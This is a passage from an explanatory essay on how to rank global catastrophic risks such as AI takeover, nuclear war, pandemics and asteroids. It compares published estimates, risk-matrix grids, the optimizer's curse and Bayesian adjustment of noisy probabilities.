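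Some researchers prefer not to express such wide uncertainty as a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends recording the evidence for an outcome separately from the evidence against it. If you have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank, the evidence supports a star on one face in six, which Lohn calls Belief. The three hidden faces could also have stars, so a star is possible on four faces in six, which he calls Plausibility. Someone who has to give one probability might say one in three, the share of stars among the visible faces.

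According to Lohn, a 25% estimate of AI catastrophe could come from someone who is 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't. It could also come from someone with 0.1% certainty that it will, 0.3% certainty that it won't, and no idea about the remaining 99.6%. A policymaker would want to know which, but the second person's answer can't be used to rank AI against other risks, because its Belief is close to zero and its Plausibility is close to 100%. AI would rank near the bottom by Belief and at the top by Plausibility, and policymakers would still have to decide which risks to fund.

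### Ord's ranking and its revision

The best-known published ranking is in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He revisited four of the dangers in a 2024 talk.

| Risk | Ord's 2020 estimate | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
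| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | Mixed, for pandemics in general |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | Not discussed |

Ord gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, far above natural ones. Someone who combined both kinds under "pandemics" would put them second.

Every outcome in this table is an existential catastrophe, so Ord could rank by probability alone if he treated all such catastrophes as equally bad. Counting only existential catastrophes simplifies the ranking, but it leaves out most of the harm expected from pandemics and climate change. For example, a pandemic that killed 500 million people would not count if humanity recovered.

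The numbers are Ord's personal judgements. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a discussion of the book, quotes his warning that they show only "the right order of magnitude". Nuclear war and climate change have the same estimate, but one risk could therefore be several times larger than the other. The estimates for AI and asteroids differ by a factor of 100,000, which rounding cannot explain.

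*The Precipice Revisited* gave no new figures because Ord had mostly rounded the originals to the nearest factor of ten and none had moved that far. It did give reasons to think the risk of nuclear war had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian weapons was due to expire in February 2026, and a foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. Ord had not rated nuclear war higher in 2020 partly because scientists knew of no way for existing arsenals to cause extinction, but he now expected those arsenals to grow.

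For pandemics, he weighed the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines against low spending on future defences and the possibility that AI would help people make biological weapons. For AI, he thought competition between large companies had made matters worse and government attention had made them better. He was also somewhat reassured that language models were not inherently agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by taking actions.

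That reassurance has since weakened. By October 2026 the British government was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Ord had expected people to build agents from language models, but had hoped developers could first use safer systems to prepare for agents.

### An assessment without a ranking

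In their assessment for the US government, Willis and colleagues declined to multiply probability by harm. They gave no overall probability for pandemics or AI, and they doubted that even structured elicitation would work well for risks that are very new or poorly understood.

Willis and colleagues expected the risk from asteroids to stay the same or fall over the next decade. They thought the risks from nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and AI were rising, although they had little confidence about how much the risk from AI would change.

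They also drew a chart with the geographic extent of the harm on one axis and the quality of the evidence on the other, to suggest what kind of action suits each danger. Governments can make detailed plans where the evidence is good, but where it is poor they should pay for research and choose measures that would help in many different futures. This advice is sensible, but it can't settle whether a government should spend its next billion dollars on vaccines or AI safety.

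Readers can still draw comparisons from such an assessment. In AEI's *Global Existential Risks*, Roger Pielke emphasises that the RAND researchers did not identify climate change as an existential risk. This is a kind of ranking because it separates climate change from dangers that might end humanity, but it does not rule out climate change killing more people this decade than any of those dangers.

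### The UK's worst-case scenarios

The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the UK government's internal assessment of national risks. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Officials place most of them on a common scale, with one score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact.

According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of an event that they consider plausible after excluding very unlikely extremes. Experts from government, industry, universities and charities then challenge it. The impact score reflects the worst effects across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and essential services.

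| Likelihood score | Chance of the event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The chance covers the next five years for accidents and natural events, but only the next two for deliberate attacks, because threats from people change faster. Two events with the same score can therefore have quite different annual rates. A 5% chance is about 2.5% a year over two years, but about 1% a year over five.

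A pandemic gets 4 for likelihood and the maximum of 5 for impact. Its scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. A version of the scenario published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) adds that 2.5% of those people would die, or about 840,000 people in the UK. The Cabinet Office notes that this assumes neither government action nor changes in people's behaviour slow the disease.

Multiplying the figures behind the scores overstates the expected deaths from pandemics, because it treats every pandemic as the worst plausible one. By that method, a 5% to 25% chance of 840,000 deaths in five years comes to between 8,400 and 42,000 expected deaths a year.

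The historical record suggests that this is a serious overestimate. The 840,000 deaths are about 1.25% of the UK's population. Marani and colleagues' corrected curve implies that a pandemic killing that share of humanity over two years would happen about once in 850 years. A 5% to 25% chance in five years implies one every 17 to 100 years. Officials may think modern conditions have made severe pandemics much more common, or the likelihood may cover milder pandemics than the scenario describes. GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* reports that a separate official health assessment put the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25%, which suggests that the estimate depends heavily on how a pandemic is defined.

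Worst-case scenarios are still useful for planning. A hospital manager needs to know how many beds a bad pandemic might require, and an average that includes many years without one would help little. A ranking by expected harm, however, must also include the mild cases and the extreme ones. Officials score the scenario as catastrophic, but its death rate would have to be eight times as high to reach the threshold for global catastrophe used here.

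Nuclear war is harder to find in the register. The government lists a nuclear "miscalculation" that does not involve the UK or its allies, and keeps some of its most sensitive scenarios unpublished. The Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, from an earlier edition, describes a limited war between two other states, followed by famine, higher food prices and migration. Officials were mainly assessing its effects on Britain, so an analyst ranking worldwide harm would have to give much more weight to people in the countries attacked.

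### Where AI and climate change go

The British government treats climate change and AI as "chronic" risks, which weaken a country over many years, and handles them separately from other risks. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 chronic risks, including shortages of skilled workers and bacteria that resist antibiotics. Officials thought conventional estimates of probability and impact worked less well for such lasting, interconnected problems. They reviewed the evidence, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another, but did not rank them.

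This makes some sense for climate change, which is already happening. Its effects also appear in the main register as heatwaves and floods. But anyone who looks only at the register's grid will see the damage from climate change split among several entries, with no single entry to compare with a pandemic.

The chronic label fits AI takeover badly, because a takeover could be sudden as well as gradual. In its October 2026 announcement, the Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving AI agents might unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. That is close to the government's description of an acute risk.

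In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the government that a separate AI risk register, kept by the science and technology department, already included them. In its new national register, published in July, the government still treated AI as a chronic risk but added several cyber attack scenarios that AI could make worse. The government therefore recognises loss of control as a risk but does not show whether it ranks above or below a pandemic.

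### How grids can put risks in the wrong order

A likelihood–impact grid replaces numbers with broad categories, so two very different risks can receive the same rating. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) identifies a pandemic and a failure of the water supply as the most severe risks in the new register, both with high likelihood and catastrophic impact. Losing drinking water would be a disaster, but it would be unlikely to kill anywhere near 840,000 people.

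Part of the problem is that the highest score for deaths has no upper limit and the lowest score for likelihood has no lower limit. In the register's 2023 edition, the highest score for deaths began just above 1,000, so a disaster with 1,100 deaths got the same score as one with 840,000. Likewise, a 0.19% chance in five years gets the same likelihood score as the chance of about 0.00005% that an undiscovered kilometre-sized asteroid will hit Earth.

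A grid can also reverse the order of two risks. Suppose one event has a 24% chance of killing 900 people and another has a 6% chance of killing 1,100. Both get 4 for likelihood, but the second gets a higher impact score on the 2023 scale, even though its expected harm is 66 deaths and the first's is 216.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that choosing the boxes better cannot fully solve this problem. Risks with the same expected harm lie along a curve, because a higher probability can make up for a smaller harm. The boxes have straight sides, so these curves cut across them. Some risks in a higher-rated box will have less expected harm than some in a lower-rated one, unless the ratings are so coarse that they separate very little.

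Cox gave an example in which a grid is worse than guessing. Measure probability and harm from 0 to 1, and divide each scale at 0.5. A risk is "low" if both values are below 0.5, "high" if both are above, and "medium" otherwise. Now suppose that the more harmful risks are less likely, so that:

probability = 0.75 − harm

A risk with a probability and a harm of 0.375 is rated low and has an expected harm of 0.14. A risk with a probability of 0.70 and a harm of 0.05 is rated medium, but its expected harm is only 0.035. All along the line, low risks have an expected harm above 0.125 and medium risks have an expected harm below 0.125. Someone who always dealt with the medium risk first would therefore always choose wrongly, while someone who chose at random would be right half the time.

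The example is artificial, but large disasters do tend to be rarer than small ones, and this is the pattern that makes grids unreliable. Cox found that grids work much better when the more likely risks are also the more harmful, but almost anyone could rank those risks without a grid.

Another of Cox's results is a particular problem for ranking global catastrophes. If officials colour the boxes green, yellow and red, and want every red risk to have more expected harm than every green one, they cannot colour any box in the lowest likelihood band red. That band includes probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, so each box in it contains risks with almost no expected harm, however bad the event would be.

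The superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction by 2100 equals about 0.06% every five years if the risk is constant. Every route to extinction would therefore fall in the lowest likelihood band on the UK's scale. Officials could still colour these risks red, which might be a wise precaution, but the grid would no longer be a reliable guide to expected harm. Adding more bands at the bottom would help, as would writing the estimated probability and death toll next to each risk.

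The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) calls the register a planning tool and says it is not meant to predict events. The government does not present its grid as a way to divide money between risks either. A rough grid may be good enough to decide which emergencies need a plan, but it is a poor basis for comparing pandemics with asteroids, whose probabilities differ by a factor of thousands.

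### Opinion surveys

Some published rankings measure opinion about risks rather than expected harm. The most widely reported is the World Economic Forum's, in *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). The Forum asks leaders and specialists from business, government, universities and charities to rate how severe each risk on a list will be over two years and over ten, then ranks the risks by average score. Respondents don't have to estimate a death toll or a probability, so a high rank may mean that many people expect moderate trouble. The list also mixes causes with consequences. It includes political division, extreme weather and war as separate risks, even though either of the first two could contribute to a war.

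Expert elicitation also collects opinions, but it produces estimates such as a 4% chance of 800 million deaths, from which an analyst can calculate expected harm, as they can't from a severity score of 5 out of 7.

Opinion surveys also reflect what people are paying attention to. BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruptions, found that only 3.4% of the practitioners it surveyed named pandemics or other non-occupational disease as a top concern for the next five to ten years. Practitioners were more worried about cyber security, climate and AI. Nothing in the historical record suggests that pandemics became rare once COVID-19 left the news. Based on the superforecasters' figures, pandemics still have the highest expected deaths of the five risks.

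## Whether weaker evidence should lower a risk's rank

AI ranks far above asteroids by expected deaths, but the AI probability is based on people's judgement, while the asteroid probability is based largely on telescope observations. Some people would rank AI lower because its evidence is weaker. Others would leave it where it is, and a few would rank it higher because nobody can rule out the worst outcomes.

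### The case for using the average

An analyst who is unsure of a probability should use the weighted average of the candidate probabilities, as with the reference classes for AI. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, illustrate this with two urns of marbles and a prize for drawing a red one. One urn is 40% red and the other is 80% red, but you can't tell which is which. Your chance of winning is 60%, the same as if you drew from a single urn you knew was 60% red.

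In a series of meetings in spring 2011, advisers gave President Obama estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They ranged from 30% or 40% up to 95%. Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion" and settled on about 50%. Four of the estimates (40%, 60%, 80% and 95%) average 69%, so he seems to have given extra weight to the lower estimates.

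Friedman and Zeckhauser add that caution should not change a probability. If it did, a cautious analyst would lower the chance that a raid will find its target but raise the chance of a terrorist attack, even if the evidence were equally thin for both. People who particularly want to avoid a disaster should count it as more harmful without changing its probability.

On this view, a vague estimate of 2% ranks the same as a well-measured 2%. But if the same unknown rate applies every year, averaging the possible annual rates first overstates the risk over a longer period. A known annual risk of 1% gives a 63% chance of at least one event in a century. If the annual risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the average is still 1%, but the chance over a century is only 43%. An analyst should therefore convert each possible rate to a probability for the whole period before averaging.

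### The optimizer's curse

This argument assumes that the analyst has the right average. An estimate can be unbiased, with errors that average zero, and still tend to be too high once it ranks first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. Similarly, a builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the costs.

Suppose three projects are equally valuable and the estimate of each project's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 too high on average. This overestimate shrinks as the differences between the true values grow.

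| Gap between true values | Chance of picking the best project | Average overestimate of the project picked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). A mistake in their original simulation had made the problem look much smaller, with an overestimate of 0.22 at a gap of 1.

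Estimates of rare disasters can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If five risks were equally likely and each estimate had a standard deviation of one factor of ten, the highest estimate would typically be about 15 times the true probability.

The ranking may still be right. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the error is expecting too much of the chosen option, which may still be the best choice. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the top one is still the best choice. But noisier estimates spread further in both directions, so they are more likely to reach the top by chance. This problem is extreme in a list that includes both asteroids and AI takeover.

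### Pulling noisy estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler recommend "disciplined skepticism", which means combining each estimate with a prior using Bayes' rule. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) describes a similar method used by BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. The site in effect gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at its average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews would therefore score 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70.

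Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and wrote the essay, was objecting to donors who chose charities by rough calculations of expected value. He proposed a general version of the beer rule. If the prior and the error both follow bell curves:

adjusted estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m is the average of the prior, s is its standard deviation, x is the new estimate and e is the standard deviation of its error. Doubling e cuts an estimate's weight to a quarter.

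Very small probabilities are easier to handle as base-10 logarithms, so that 1 in 10,000 becomes −4, 1% becomes −2 and 10% becomes −1. Suppose an analyst initially thinks that a feared danger typically has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe this century, with a standard deviation of 1 on this scale, or a factor of ten. A noisy calculation then puts one danger at 10%, with an error of 2, or a factor of 100. A firm calculation puts another at 1%, with an error of 0.3, or a factor of two.

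The noisy estimate becomes (−4 − 0.25) ÷ 1.25, which is −3.4, or 0.04%. The firm estimate becomes −2.17, or 0.7%. The danger first estimated to be ten times less likely than the other is now estimated to be 17 times more likely.

But these results are medians, and expected harm requires the mean. The mean is higher because a few large possibilities pull it up:

mean ≈ median × e^(2.65v)

In this formula, v is the variance that remains after the adjustment. The noisy estimate has a v of 0.8, which raises it from 0.04% to 0.3%, and the firm estimate has a v of 0.08, which raises it from 0.7% to 0.9%. The firm estimate still ranks first, but by a factor of less than three. The gap narrows because wide uncertainty leaves more room for the risk to be large, even though it also reduces an estimate's weight.

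Other priors give a different order. The table shows means, with anything above 100% counted as 100%.

| Typical risk in the prior | Standard deviation of the prior | Noisy 10% becomes | Firm 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Factor of 10 | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Factor of 10 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Factor of 10 | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Factor of 100 | 8% | 1.1% |

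With a spread of a factor of ten, the two dangers swap ranks when the typical risk is about 1 in 2,500. So weak evidence lowers a risk's rank only if the analyst starts out sceptical and fairly sure of that scepticism.

Choosing the prior raises the reference class problem again, as GiveWell acknowledged. Karnofsky recalled that when BeerAdvocate reduced its number of imaginary reviews, little-known beers overtook famous ones. A reader, David Barry, worked through a similar case for charities, assuming that an estimate of $100 per life saved came from the top 5% of them. A typical charity then spends about $4,500 per life saved if the middle 95% differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten.

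Toby Ord agreed in a comment that people should adjust noisy estimates. Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test, for example, will probably score lower on the next. But he pointed out that an adjusted expected value is still an expected value, so Karnofsky had improved the calculation without replacing the principle. Ord also doubted that bell curves, even on a logarithmic scale, describe every subject. The shape matters most for the extravagant claims behind the tiny-probability objection. Suppose the prior and the error are both bell curves on an ordinary scale, the prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the error's standard deviation equals the claimed benefit, X. The claim is then worth X/(X² + 1), so a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01.

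Karnofsky himself applies the adjustment to the value of actions. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), he calls it "highly flawed" to treat a probability as tiny because one is unsure of it. He compares winning $100 on a coin flip with winning $100 if a little-known business goes public, which someone guesses is also 50% likely. Both have an expected value of $50, but he would give other considerations, such as a poor record as an investor, more weight in the second case. He has long thought that reducing catastrophic risks is a promising use of money, and he supports precautions against the most threatening dangers.

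Applying the formula to probabilities therefore goes beyond what he recommends, but it is a useful test of the ranking. The next table uses the central estimates and ranges for a global catastrophe by 2100, with each range treated as a 90% interval.

| Risk | Average without a prior | With a prior of 1 in 10,000 | With a prior of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.5% | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
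| Natural pandemic | 3% | 1.4% | 2.6% |

Both priors have a spread of a factor of ten. AI drops from first to third with the sceptical prior and to second with the milder one. The adjustment probably overcorrects, because the superforecasters behind the AI figure usually start from base rates and adjust from there. Pulling their answers towards another prior may count the same scepticism twice. The adjustment suits the raw output of a model better, where the formula for allowing for a mistaken model has a similar effect.

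### Unknown odds and precaution

Many people care about how well they know a probability, as well as how high it is. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known example in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black marbles, and another contains red and black marbles in unknown proportions. Most people choose to draw from the urn with known odds, whether the prize is for drawing red or for drawing black.

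Friedman and Zeckhauser call it irrational to prefer the known urn for both red and black. Preferring it for red implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the other urn, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%. Defenders of the preference reply that people need not have a single probability in mind for the unknown urn. They may just dislike depending on odds that nobody can tell them.

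People with ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, should find a vague threat worse than a well-measured one with the same average harm, so this dislike does not lower AI's rank among dangers. If drawing a red ball meant paying a fine, they would still choose an urn with a known mix of colors over one with an unknown mix. They may also be reluctant to fund AI safety research, because nobody knows the odds that it will work.

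Some philosophers and statisticians represent a belief as a range of probabilities, with no single best figure inside it. On a strict version of this approach, one risk outranks another only if it is more likely whichever figures you choose from the two ranges. The ranges for a global catastrophe are 0.1% to 20% for AI, 1.4% to 12% for nuclear war and 0.3% to 6% for natural pandemics. These ranges all overlap, so the strict version does not rank the three risks against each other. It does rank all three above asteroids, whose range ends at 0.015%.

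That may be an honest result, but it is little help to someone dividing a budget. As with Lohn's Belief and Plausibility, the order depends on which end of the range an official uses. Ranking by the top of the range puts AI first, then nuclear war, then pandemics, while ranking by the bottom puts nuclear war first and AI third. The official would have to justify the choice of end as carefully as the choice of a prior.

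The precautionary principle favours the top of the range. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This principle is a good reason not to ignore AI takeover until there is proof, but it is less useful when the precaution might also do serious harm. Halting AI development could delay medical treatments, and some critics think restrictions would make a catastrophe more likely. An official then has to compare two uncertain harms, which requires at least rough probabilities for both.

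### Three meanings of confidence

Analysts often attach "low confidence" to an estimate without saying what they mean. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, separate three ideas:

- **Reliability of the evidence** is how far an estimate rests on facts about the case and how little on prior beliefs.
- **Range of reasonable opinion** is how widely sensible people could differ.
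- **Responsiveness** is how much the estimate would probably change with more study, given the time and money available.

The evidence for an estimate can be strong in one respect and weak in another. Climate projections come from detailed simulations, but scientists who use different models still disagree. Predictions about war between great powers a few years from now depend heavily on speculation, but further study may do little to change them.

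In standard decision theory, the reliability of the evidence does not directly affect a choice. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that it still matters ethically, because many people think governments should not cause harm without concrete evidence. In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden told President Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme. But analysts could not find the programme's other parts, so Hayden could offer this judgement only with low confidence. Bush decided not to bomb the reactor, because his policy on pre-emptive attacks required an imminent threat.

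Waiting also carried little risk, since analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon. The evidence about Abbottabad was weaker, but Obama ordered the raid in spring 2011, when officials had run out of practical ways to improve that evidence and bin Laden might have left at any time.

The evidence on AI takeover is not very reliable, and opinions about the risk vary widely. Estimates also seem unlikely to respond much to new information in the short run, since no event before 2030 seemed likely to bring the Forecasting Research Institute's worried group and sceptics much closer together. This weakens the case for postponing every decision until the experts agree, though it is no reason to trust either group's figure.

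### Whether governments may act on such numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give a political reason to set these estimates aside. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it should not impose restrictions on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, if a government banned companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, the ban would restrict the companies and their users, and both could fairly ask how officials had estimated the risk.

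Narayanan and Kapoor are especially worried about multiplying such probabilities by enormous harms. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify stopping AI development. They don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using the forecasts.

The argument for giving less weight to weakly supported risks is strongest against coercive measures. Funding vaccine research or tests of AI systems also has costs, but it doesn't forbid anything. A government could reasonably require better evidence for a ban than for a research grant, and still use a weakly supported estimate when deciding which research to fund.

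One reply is that refusing to give a number still implies one. Friedman and Zeckhauser make this point about intelligence analysts, and Graves made a similar one about nuclear war. Officials who would fund a safety programme if the risk were 1%, but don't fund it, are acting as though the risk is below 1%. This inference fails if they have another reason not to fund it, such as a belief that the programme would violate people's rights, but it is hard to avoid for ordinary spending decisions.

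There is also good evidence that numerical judgements about one-off events can be informative. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues studied more than a million forecasts of over 500 events, such as whether a leader would lose power. When they rounded superforecasters' probabilities to seven categories, like those US intelligence analysts use, the average error rose by 6% or 10%, depending on how they spaced the categories. The superforecasters' fine distinctions therefore contained information that rounding removed.

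Words can also mislead more than numbers, so replacing a doubtful number with an adjective is no improvement. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military chiefs thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he apparently took to mean something better. The tournaments don't show that anyone can forecast extinction by 2100, because the events in them resolved quickly enough for people to learn from their mistakes.

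Cremer and Kemp raise a different problem of legitimacy, about whose values a ranking reflects. They argue that much existential risk research relies on moral views few people hold, including the view that it is overwhelmingly important to create as many happy future people as possible. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories that judge acts by their results. They want the public to help decide which futures matter, through organised deliberation and surveys. Their objection would apply even if we knew every probability exactly, and it is a good reason to publish separate rankings for deaths and extinction.

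Readers of a ranking also need to see the evidence behind each number. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that expert knowledge has little practical value unless people know how sound it is. Quietly lowering AI's figure to reflect doubt would hide the original estimate and the size of the adjustment. It is better to print the estimate, its range and its source together, and show any adjustment separately.

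### From a ranking to a budget

Even a perfect ranking would not show where to spend the next dollar. The benefit of spending also depends on how much of the harm it would prevent:

deaths prevented = expected deaths × share prevented

Natural pandemics cause about 2.5 million expected deaths a year, and asteroids about 500. Suppose one programme would reduce pandemic deaths by 0.01% and another, at the same cost, would halve asteroid deaths. Each would save 250 lives a year, even though the first risk is 5,000 times as large as the second. The relevant percentage is the reduction that extra money would achieve after governments and charities have paid for the easiest measures.

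For AI takeover, the share of the risk that an intervention would remove is as hard to estimate as the risk itself. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that policymakers need to know what an intervention would change, which a probability of doom alone doesn't show. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could oppose a safety programme because they think it would fail, while someone who puts it at 0.5% could support the same programme because they think it is cheap and likely to work.

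Weak evidence most clearly affects the value of learning more about a risk. If a danger has an 8% chance of being real, and $10 billion of protection would prevent $100 billion of damage if it is, the protection isn't worth buying because its expected benefit is only $8 billion. But a study that showed whether the danger was real would let the government buy protection only if it was. Before subtracting its cost, the study would be worth 0.08 × ($100 billion − $10 billion), or $7.2 billion. If the 8% were instead a known chance, like the odds in a dice game, no study could improve on it.

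Poor evidence can move a risk down the list for expensive protection and up the list for research, provided the research can give an answer in time to act on it. Asteroid surveys can find a dangerous object decades before it arrives. Research on AI takeover might not produce its clearest answer until it is too late to use it.

Another way to deal with weak evidence is to look for policies that do well across many estimates of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help on balance even if the extinction risk from AI were negligible. The figures below are invented net benefits in arbitrary units.

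| Policy | If AI risk is low | If AI risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Require companies to report serious AI incidents | +1 | +5 |
| Halt AI development | −50 | +100 |

Incident reporting has the highest expected benefit for anyone who puts the chance that the risk is high below about 35%. People who put that chance at 2% and people who put it at 30% can therefore support the same policy without agreeing on the probability.

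Above 35%, halting development is the better choice. Another reader of the essay asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Reporting does help in this example, but it gives up most of the possible benefit. It could still be a sensible first step, even for people close to the threshold, if a halt remained possible later, because the incidents companies reported would help show which column of the table applies.
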